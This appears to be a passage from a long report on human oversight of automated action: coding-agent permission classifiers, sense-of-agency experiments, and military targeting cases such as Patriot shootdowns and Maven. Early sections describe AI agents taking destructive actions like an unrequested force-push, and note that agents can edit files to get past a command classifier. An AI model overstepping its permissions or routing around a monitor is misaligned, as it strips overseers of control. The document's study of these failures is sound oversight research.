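In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated an earlier approval as covering a later, similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix that helped more than it hurt.

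The tester experiment could not reveal much about this weakness, because the dangerous command came from the researchers and nobody had said anything resembling a request for it. That may partly explain why the classifier did somewhat better there, though Anthropic had also improved it by then. The 52 cases are also biased. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

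Anthropic concluded in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure. In August, the company still advised users to review such changes themselves.

Vague instructions make the problem much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that had a clear goal but left the target, the extent of the change or its risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of the changes never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder. Of the changes that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous tasks on purpose, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. But they show a gap in the second step of the checks, because an agent can sometimes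 edit a file to do what the classifier would have blocked as a command.

The text of a command can also fail to show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that in 31 of 290 reports of incidents with agents, the user had seen a prompt that showed the command but not its effects on files. A classifier that reads the same text has the same difficulty. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine instruction to clear out old files and rebuild a program, which deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another.

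The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, gives a model a summary of what changed, and keeps the changes or undoes them. In tests where a tool secretly destroyed a file, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and at least 35.3% with six other systems. This works for changes that stay on one machine, but not for actions like a bank transfer, which cannot be tried out and undone in the same way.

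### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and normally cuts off its network access. Actions within these limits run without review. Codex has to ask before it goes beyond them, and a second Codex agent answers in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

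*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

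The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. Trębacz and colleagues rightly count this as evidence of usability. The same article warns that users may manually approve commands they do not understand, so the reviewer's agreement with them does not establish that a command was safe. To measure safety, OpenAI tested the reviewer on artificial cases in which an agent went too far, and it denied 90.3% of them. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of 52 such cases, but these were real, so the two figures do not show which system is better.

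The designs differ in what the reviewing model receives. OpenAI's reviewer gets the results of earlier commands and can look things up, so it could check where job abc123 came from, but it is also exposed to any hostile text in those results.

Claude Code and Codex also return control to the user differently. Claude Code resumes prompting the user after repeated blocks, whereas Codex abandons the current turn after three denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can then approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer considers that approval and may still refuse. User approval doesn't guarantee that an action will get past Claude Code's hard blocks either. In both products, a user who disagrees can switch to another mode or run the command by hand, so the classifier has authority only while the user stays in the mode.

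### Commands and plans

By August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of the prompts for individual commands. That does not prove inattention, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 3% of the commands were bad. The figure is worrying because of the tester experiment.

The same users reject 39% of plans. In plan mode, Claude reads the project and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the code until the user accepts that plan. The user can send the plan back with comments or rewrite it directly. After accepting it, they can have auto mode handle the steps or review each edit themselves.

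People evidently still exercise judgement over plans. They see a plan once, before the work starts, and it describes in ordinary language something they want done. They are also well placed to judge it, since they usually know whether they wanted the login page redesigned, whereas few can tell at a glance what a long shell command will delete.

However, the two rejection rates measure different things. Users send plans back as part of working out what to build, so many of the 39% were probably changes of preference unrelated to danger. Anthropic did not test how many users would find a dangerous step planted in a plan.

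Other evidence suggests that experienced users move their attention away from individual approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that these users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. If so, a fall in refusals could partly mean that users now step in at other moments. This is another source of error for a model trained on past approvals. The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approvals may be weak evidence of what they wanted.

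*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes that agents confirm the goal and scope of a task before they start. This could help with the consent errors in Anthropic's 52 cases, since a plan that mentioned the force-push would have let the user approve or reject it. Some products add a second check at the end. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and again when the code is finished.

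Deciding in advance seems to be harder when there is no particular task to think about. In a third group of Yan's experiment, 35 people set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They later approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, more than either of the other groups. Writing the rules did not make these users strict, although the groups are not fully comparable because people who chose "never" for a type of action did not see prompts about it.

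A finance manager could similarly approve a list of the day's payments each morning and leave a classifier to check the individual transfers. This would help with the €40,000 payment only if the list showed that the supplier's bank details had changed overnight.

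## Feeling in control and being in control

A finance manager who approves the day's payments in the morning may feel in control of every later transfer, including any that a classifier stops. Psychologists call this feeling of having caused an action the sense of agency. It is usually accurate, but experimenters can test whether it persists when a machine starts an action the person was about to take. If people still report that they acted, an overseer's sincere statement "I made that decision" is weaker evidence than it seems.

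### Measuring the feeling

The simplest method is to ask the person for a rating after each action, typically from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

A less direct method uses people's perception of time. The gap between a movement and its effect seems shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary, a phenomenon researchers call intentional binding. If a tone sounds 750 milliseconds after someone presses a key and they estimate the gap at 650, their estimate is 100 milliseconds too short. Researchers interpret a larger underestimate as a stronger sense of agency. People can't easily adjust their estimates to make themselves look good.

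*Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) explains how someone can feel they caused an action that a machine began. It draws on the psychologist Daniel Wegner's view that people feel agency when a thought comes just before an action, the result fits the thought, and nothing else seems to have caused it. A machine can meet all three conditions if it makes the movement the person intends at about the right moment. People also take around 200 milliseconds to become conscious of an intention, which makes it harder to notice that the machine moved first.

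### Moving the finger early

Kasahara and colleagues tested this by sending electrical pulses to the muscle that bends the ring finger. Twelve people each tapped a target on a touchscreen 50 times, as fast as they could, and rated every tap. The pulse came at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling.

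When the pulse came as the target appeared, people tapped far faster than they could have alone, but their average rating was only 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, the rating was 6.81, but the pulse no longer saved any time. Between these extremes, agency fell as the time gained increased. With the sign arranged to show this, the fitted curve is

*A* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(0.017(*g* − 77.6))),

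where *g* is the number of milliseconds gained and *A* is agency on a scale from 0 to 1. A gain of 40 milliseconds gives about 0.65, a gain of 80 gives 0.49, and a gain of 160 gives 0.20. The researchers chose 80 milliseconds as an equal compromise between speed and agency. For a typical reaction time of 280 milliseconds, and a delay of 40 between the pulse and the tap, the pulse has to come 280 − 80 − 40 = 160 milliseconds after the target appears.

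Twelve new people then tried that timing. They felt significantly more agency than when the pulse came as the target appeared, but significantly less than when they moved the finger themselves, so the paper's subtitle, which describes faster reactions "Without Compromising Agency", is too strong. This group was also quicker to begin with, averaging 229 milliseconds in practice, so by the same arithmetic the pulse would have made them only about 29 milliseconds faster.

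In other trials, the same people relaxed and let the pulse move the finger. These taps were not significantly slower, which suggests that the pulse produced the movement whether or not the person was trying to tap. Yet people rated their agency much higher when they meant to tap than when they relaxed (an average of 1.1), so the feeling depended on their intention even though the machine caused the tap.

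### When the person wants something else

Kasahara and colleagues deliberately left choice out of these trials, so everyone wanted to tap and there was only one target. *Whose Touch is This?* (Tajima and colleagues, 2022) added a choice. Fifteen people saw the words "red" and "blue", each printed in the other colour, and had to tap the correct one with the left or right hand under time pressure. The stimulator moved a finger on the correct or incorrect side at one of seven moments between 100 and 600 milliseconds after the words appeared.

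When the person and the machine chose the same side, the person's sense of agency again changed gradually with timing. People also took more credit for the shared answer when it was right than when it was wrong. An overseer might similarly remember a successful intervention as their own decision and a mistaken one as the system's.

When the person and the machine chose different sides, the ratings were high if the person's own finger landed first and low if the stimulated finger did. But people in this experiment could feel both hands move, so they knew that something had gone against their intention. A manager who approves a prepared stop without first forming a view has no intention of their own to compare it with.

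### Waiting for the muscle's first signal

A machine doesn't need to predict what someone will do if it responds once they start to do it. In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe a device that detects electrical activity in a muscle and stimulates that muscle within about 0.3 milliseconds. Stimulation at this point still saves time because a muscle takes tens of milliseconds to produce a useful force after the first signal, and electrical stimulation makes it contract faster than a voluntary command does.

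In a simple reaction test with 12 people, the device cut the average reaction time from 198.6 to 175.3 milliseconds. The participants then did a "go/no-go" task, in which they had to press a sensor when a green light came on and do nothing when a red one did. Tanaka and colleagues compared their device with a method based on that of Kasahara and colleagues, which stimulated participants about 179 milliseconds after either light, whatever they had decided.

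| Average result | Myo-Action | Fixed-time stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time, green light | 242 ms | 232 ms |
| Agency out of 7, green light | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Agency out of 7, red light | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Correct responses | 89.2% | 50.4% |

Half the lights were red, so a score of 50.4% means that the fixed-time pulse made people press on nearly every red light, even though they had decided not to move. Some gave up trying to resist, and one said, "I just stopped paying attention". They no longer controlled the outcome, so they had no reason to watch the light.

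Myo-Action gained about 16 milliseconds in this task, compared with unassisted practice trials. Those trials always came first, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The 23-millisecond figure is more reliable because the researchers varied the order of the two conditions. The device also sometimes fired when the person had not meant to press.

*Primed Action* (Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes, 2025) tested an even gentler method, which saved less time. A magnetic pulse made the brain's movement area more excitable without moving the hand. Agency was not significantly lower than with a dummy pulse, but the speed-up was only about 8 milliseconds and was not significant in the study's main statistical test. The paper also warns against comparing ratings across experiments, because people judge each condition against the others they have tried. The 5.3 for Myo-Action can therefore be compared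 with the 3.5 beside it, but not with scores from the 2019 study.

### Predicting a decision or detecting one

A system that acts on a prediction can save much more time than one that waits for the person to decide. In the first tapping experiment, some pulses came before the target had appeared. But such a system will sometimes carry out an action the person has rejected. A system that waits mostly avoids this, but it can only shorten the time between the decision and the action, which is a few hundredths of a second for a finger tap.

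In an office, carrying out a decision may take much longer than making it. Suppose the finance manager needs one minute to decide to stop a payment and four minutes to arrange the stop with the bank. A system could prepare the paperwork when it forecasts the stop, but send it only when the manager decides. This would save four of the five minutes without stopping a payment the manager wanted to make. Version A of the payments system works this way, although the prepared stop might still influence the manager's decision.

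The experiments cannot show how overseers should make such decisions. Tapping in response to a light takes a quarter of a second and doesn't require weighing reasons, whereas even drivers taking back control of a car may need several seconds to understand the traffic. A muscle signal also shows only that someone has started to press a button, so a device like Myo-Action would speed up a habitual approval as much as a considered one.

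### Operators of automated aircraft

Supervising an aircraft is closer to an overseer's work. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) asked 13 people with no particular flying expertise to monitor a simulated flight. When another aircraft appeared on the route, the participant or the automation had to choose a new heading, set it on the controls and press a button to engage it. A message then showed whether the conflict was over.

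The researchers compared four arrangements, in which participants did all three steps, set and engaged a heading the system had chosen, only pressed the button, or just watched. They estimated the delay before the message and, after each set of nine trials, rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

With each step the system took over, the ratings fell and the estimated delays grew longer. In three of the four arrangements, the person pressed the same button at the end, so the differences between those three came from the earlier steps. The arrangement in which the person only pressed the button resembles the approval in version A. These participants seem to have recognised that pressing the button contributed less than choosing the heading. However, the sample was small, and none of the arrangements included a time-limited veto like the one in version B.

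*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review of research on agency, describes an experiment in which people felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives and the least when they had only one. A manager might therefore feel more agency when a screen offers three prepared responses than when it offers a single prepared stop, even if a model chose all three and left out the best response.

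Automation can strengthen the feeling of control. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) describes a pointing task by Wen and colleagues in which a computer ignored people's incorrect commands. Participants felt more in control than when the computer carried out every command, although they had less control, probably because they performed better and took the credit. The same paper also summarises *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), which found that moderate automation strengthened the feeling. The feeling weakened once automation exceeded 90%, even though performance kept improving, because people could no longer attribute the good results to themselves.

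### Showing what the system will do next

Some researchers have tried to restore the sense of agency by making automation more predictable. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues had people supervise an aircraft while messages announced what the system was about to do. The messages improved performance and acceptance of the system. According to Vantrepotte and colleagues, they also strengthened the sense of agency. But an announcement gives the overseer actual control only if it comes early enough for them to object and the system responds to the objection. In version C, a message reading "about to stop this payment" might make the manager feel more involved without giving them a way to prevent it.

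Displaying the system's confidence has produced less consistent results. In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), it was associated with a stronger sense of agency. Vantrepotte and colleagues then tested it with systems of varying reliability. They analyzed data from 34 participants, who had to avoid a cloud of moving dots by pressing a left or right key. On some trials participants chose the direction, and on others they had to press the key the system had chosen. They then heard a sound and estimated the delay between the key press and the sound.

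The confidence display had no significant overall effect on these estimates. Without it, people underestimated the delay by 156 milliseconds when the system chose and by 121 milliseconds when they chose for themselves. Taken at face value, this means they felt more agency when following orders, the reverse of what one would expect. With the display, that difference disappeared, and the perceived delay was shortest with the least reliable system.

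Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that intentional binding reflects how much mental effort people put into the task, since an unreliable system requires closer attention. This is plausible, but if they are right, binding is a doubtful way to find out whether an overseer feels they made a decision. In the 2012 aircraft experiment, the direct ratings agreed with the time estimates, so that result does not depend on binding alone. The 2023 experiment did not include agency ratings for comparison.

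Participants found the system more useful and more satisfying with the display, although it was equally accurate either way. When they were free to choose, they chose correctly 82.2% of the time with the display and 78.8% without it. This improvement was clear only with the most reliable system, but it is a better reason to show a system's confidence than making people feel more in control.

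## What operators did in air defence and targeting

Laboratory tasks leave out the orders, training and fear that affect what a weapon crew does with a prepared shot. The best-documented cases involve the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which detects an object by radar, classifies it and prepares a missile to intercept it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members.

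John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

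Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it therefore told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each interception. After the war, the Army trusted the mode. Hawley warned of the risks in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

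### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an airbase in Kuwait. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew saw a symbol on their screen indicating that such a missile was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

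The missing reply was weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile, because the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew and so could not answer the encrypted challenge. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the British board of inquiry thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

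The British board says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither source explains the difference. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had been a missile.

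It is also unclear whether the battery would have fired if the crew had done nothing. The British account says the crew launched the missile, which suggests a deliberate act. Hawley implies that Patriot units were in automatic mode at the time, in which case the battery would have fired without the crew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, describes the units' operating protocol as "largely automatic".

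Some of the decisions that led to the shootdown came much earlier. Patriot's programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British board thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the US investigation found no negligence by the crew and that nobody was disciplined.

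### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, a battery near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi ballistic missile, and the command centre accepted the report. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also reported a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. According to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. If the same interference produced both reports, the second provided almost no additional evidence of a missile.

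The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible launch, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The order meant that the system would now fire, rather than hold fire, if nobody intervened. The pilots Olson and Sarter studied made a similar mistake when they approved an instruction without realising how much the automation would do.

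The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which would mean a human decided to fire. But according to the official summary quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and violated procedures by doing so. That wording fits Hawley's account better.

There was no ballistic missile. As the interceptor neared the place where one should have been, it switched on its own seeker, which found the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the evidence was much clearer in hindsight. US Central Command, which ran the war, announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

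People can be slow to stop an attack even after learning it is a mistake. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes a more recent case in which a US Navy ship mistook a friendly jet for an anti-ship missile. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The investigation found that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

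### Two wrong shots in eleven

US Patriot crews took part in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and there were millions of chances for Patriot radars to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

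Suppose the radars observed friendly aircraft four million times and the system wrongly engaged two. It would have been right in 99.99995% of those observations, yet 18% of its engagements would have been mistakes. Real missiles were so rare that even a tiny error rate made false targets a large share of engagements. A crew told only that the system almost never misidentifies an aircraft would trust a prepared shot far too much.

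After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, stopped the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence, so prepared shots had to wait for approval from a distant headquarters. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive before approval can. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what effect the delay would have had.

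Later changes were less drastic:

- The Army revised the software and tested a coordination centre at battalion headquarters, so that firing decisions would no longer rest with two people in a van.
- It added misidentified aircraft to training and taught crews to question the system's classifications.
- The British recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning for all types of transponder failure.

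After these changes, crews in an operational test of the new software still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. Hawley blames this partly on poor preparation for the test, but wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script. Training had not become much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whichever mode it is in.

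### Shells, rockets and decisions made beforehand

Some weapons have to fire too quickly for any person, however well trained, to approve each shot. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres a second hits its target in 0.4 seconds. People in the tapping experiments needed more than half that time just to respond to a light. Vehicle-protection systems such as Trophy therefore fire by themselves, as do the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles and bases from mortar shells.

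People make their decisions before the attack. They choose where to put the system, which part of the sky it covers, what speeds and directions count as a threat, and when to switch it on. They can also switch it off when friendly aircraft are due. If nobody intervenes, the system fires by default, since it would be useless otherwise.

Many critics of autonomous weapons accept these systems, or object to them much less. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects. For others, it recommended limits, including on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the presence of civilians. A gun that shoots only at incoming shells over a base can satisfy most of these limits. Its targets are objects, and few harmless things move like a mortar shell. If the gun does not fire, the shell may kill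 people on the base. The gun also replaces little human judgement, because nobody could have assessed the shell in time.

The argument weakens when something carrying people can match the target criteria. Patriot fired at the Tornado under a rule for intercepting missiles, which the descending aircraft satisfied. A system's makers and users therefore have to establish what else could match its criteria where they use it, because its purpose alone doesn't make it acceptable.

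Operators can also be too cautious. Hawley still supports a high level of automation against large numbers of ballistic missiles, because operators who checked each interception could be overwhelmed and let missiles through.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Decision-support systems recommend targets to people who formally decide whether to attack. If those people do not respond, there is usually no attack, and the target is often not about to strike anyone. In principle, these systems therefore leave more room for judgement than Patriot did.

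In 2023 and 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published investigations of two such systems that they said Israel used in Gaza. The Gospel recommended buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender marked people as suspected members of armed groups. Most of what follows about how soldiers used them comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence sources.

Amoroso and colleagues cite a source who compared the work on Gospel targets to a factory. The source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced, and that there was "no time to delve deep into the target". Amoroso and colleagues also attribute to undisclosed sources the claim that automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, but Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, had given that figure in an interview before the war.

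A source said staff using Lavender often acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. According to +972's sources, the military had approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding about 90% correct. The remaining 10% included people with only a loose connection to an armed group, or none.

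Checking the target's sex would remove few of these errors. Suppose a list of 1,000 names includes 100 people marked by mistake, 10 of them women. Reviewers who reject only the women leave 90 mistakes among 990 names, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%. To find the other 90, they would have to look at why the system marked each man.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement published by the *Guardian* in April 2024. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it would be lawful.

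The military described what its directives required, while the sources alleged what people did under pressure, and these accounts could both be true of the same unit. But the two sides contradict each other about what Lavender was for, and outsiders cannot settle that without the system's records or a log of how long each review took.

+972 reported that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. Reviewing each of them for 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds would take about 12,300 hours, or a month's work for 50 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. A military that wanted longer reviews could assign that many reviewers or attack fewer people.

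### Maven and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They did so with help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes.

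*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that Maven identified high-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Sources disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

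A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not show how long anyone spent on each. Many people can review targets at once, and planners may have approved some long before the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as intended and that the people using it may have been unable to keep up. No one has published the time spent per review, so this case is harder to assess than Gaza, where each review allegedly took 20 seconds.

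The most closely examined strike hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab on the first morning. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Other counts are higher, including at least 175 in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall was built between them some time between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times.

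Much of what is known about the targeting comes from unnamed people and is reported secondhand. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, whose sources took part in the military's internal review. They said military records still listed the school site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and that Maven recommended it as a target. Some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in such recommendations. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

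The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, but that the note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems did not share it. The school also had its own website.

Accounts differ on whether reviewers had reason to look further. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers working from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said the targeting software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be partly right, since an alert that a record is old gives a reviewer a reason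 to check it but doesn't show that the building is now a school. The target was a fixed building, so it would still have been there the next day if reviewers had taken time to check.

Semafor's sources blame people and old data rather than AI, but the causes are hard to separate. Maven appears to have passed on an error that people had left in the records. It also cut list-making from hours to minutes, and people might otherwise have used some of the time saved for checking. Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. Neither account shows whether whoever approved the strike had any evidence beyond Maven's recommendation.

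An official account might answer this. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Michigan Public (2026) reports that by March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and a formal investigation had begun. Egypt Independent (2026) reports that, according to members of Congress, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the findings in April, and that Central Command then held on to it. The Pentagon had still not published the findings by late October.

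*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that introducing AI reduced harm or improved accuracy, although supporters of Maven argue that AI makes targeting more precise. A rise in deaths alone would not prove that the software caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes can change at the same time.

### The cases side by side

The table uses the same five questions for each case. The entries for Lavender and the Gospel are based on the anonymous sources, whose account the Israeli military disputes.

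| Case | What was forecast | What was prepared | Decision window | Default on silence | What the human could have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile is attacking the battery | An interceptor launch | About a minute, or under 10 seconds | Unclear; in automatic mode, fire | That the aircraft had not identified itself, but little about the wider airspace |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile is incoming | An interceptor launch | No published figure; seconds once the launchers were ready | Hold fire on standby; fire once ready | That the batteries were in automatic mode, and that two matching reports could share a cause |
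| Shell and rocket interceptors | A projectile will hit the protected area | An interception | From a fraction of a second to a few seconds | Fire | Before switching on, what else might enter the area |
| The Gospel, Gaza | A structure is a military target | A recommended target | No published figure; too short for a detailed check | No attack | The intelligence behind the recommendation, given more time |
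| Lavender, Gaza | A person belongs to an armed group | A name marked for possible attack | About 20 seconds | No attack | The target's sex; with more time, why the system marked them |
| Maven, Minab | A site is a military facility | A recommended target | No published figure | No attack, since a person had to approve | That the record was old and, from public sources, that the site held a school |

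Changing Patriot's default to holding fire would have helped in 2003, but it would have risked letting a real missile through. With Lavender and Maven, the default was already not to attack unless a person approved, but that gives no protection if reviewers approve targets out of habit or to meet a quota. Fixing that would require giving reviewers more time and better evidence for each approval.

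The operator's screen often lacked the evidence that mattered. The Patriot crew needed a working link to headquarters, which more time to decide would not have provided. At Minab, someone needed to connect the analyst's note to the target record, and the military had more than six years to do it.

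## What law and policy require of the human

A person had to approve the strike at Minab, and operators could have aborted both Patriot missiles in flight. Whether that was enough human involvement depends on the standard applied. International humanitarian law, the law of war, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. No treaty yet specifies how much of that work a person must do when software prepares the attack.

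### Control or judgment

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, in a paper on the UK's policy on autonomous weapons. It wanted a person to have such control over each attack. The group started from the premises that nobody should accept a machine applying force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any real sense. The second premise applies to a person who habitually approves prepared strikes.

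Also in 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. According to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they met informally from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in the CCW discussions partly because "meaningful" could cover very different views of what the person has to do.

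The United States prefers a standard of human judgment to one of human control. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment concerns the decision to use force, which a commander may make hours before the weapon finds a target, while control concerns what a person can make the weapon do. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government pointed out that an operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, by reflexively approving the strikes it recommends.

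So neither standard is satisfied by a rubber stamp. They differ more over silence.

| Standard | Operator approves a prepared strike | Operator merely doesn't cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Met if the operator understands the target and has a real chance to refuse | Hard to meet, except perhaps where people have already set tight limits on targets, place and time |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Met if the approval involves judgment | Can be met, if commanders exercised the judgment when they chose and activated the weapon |

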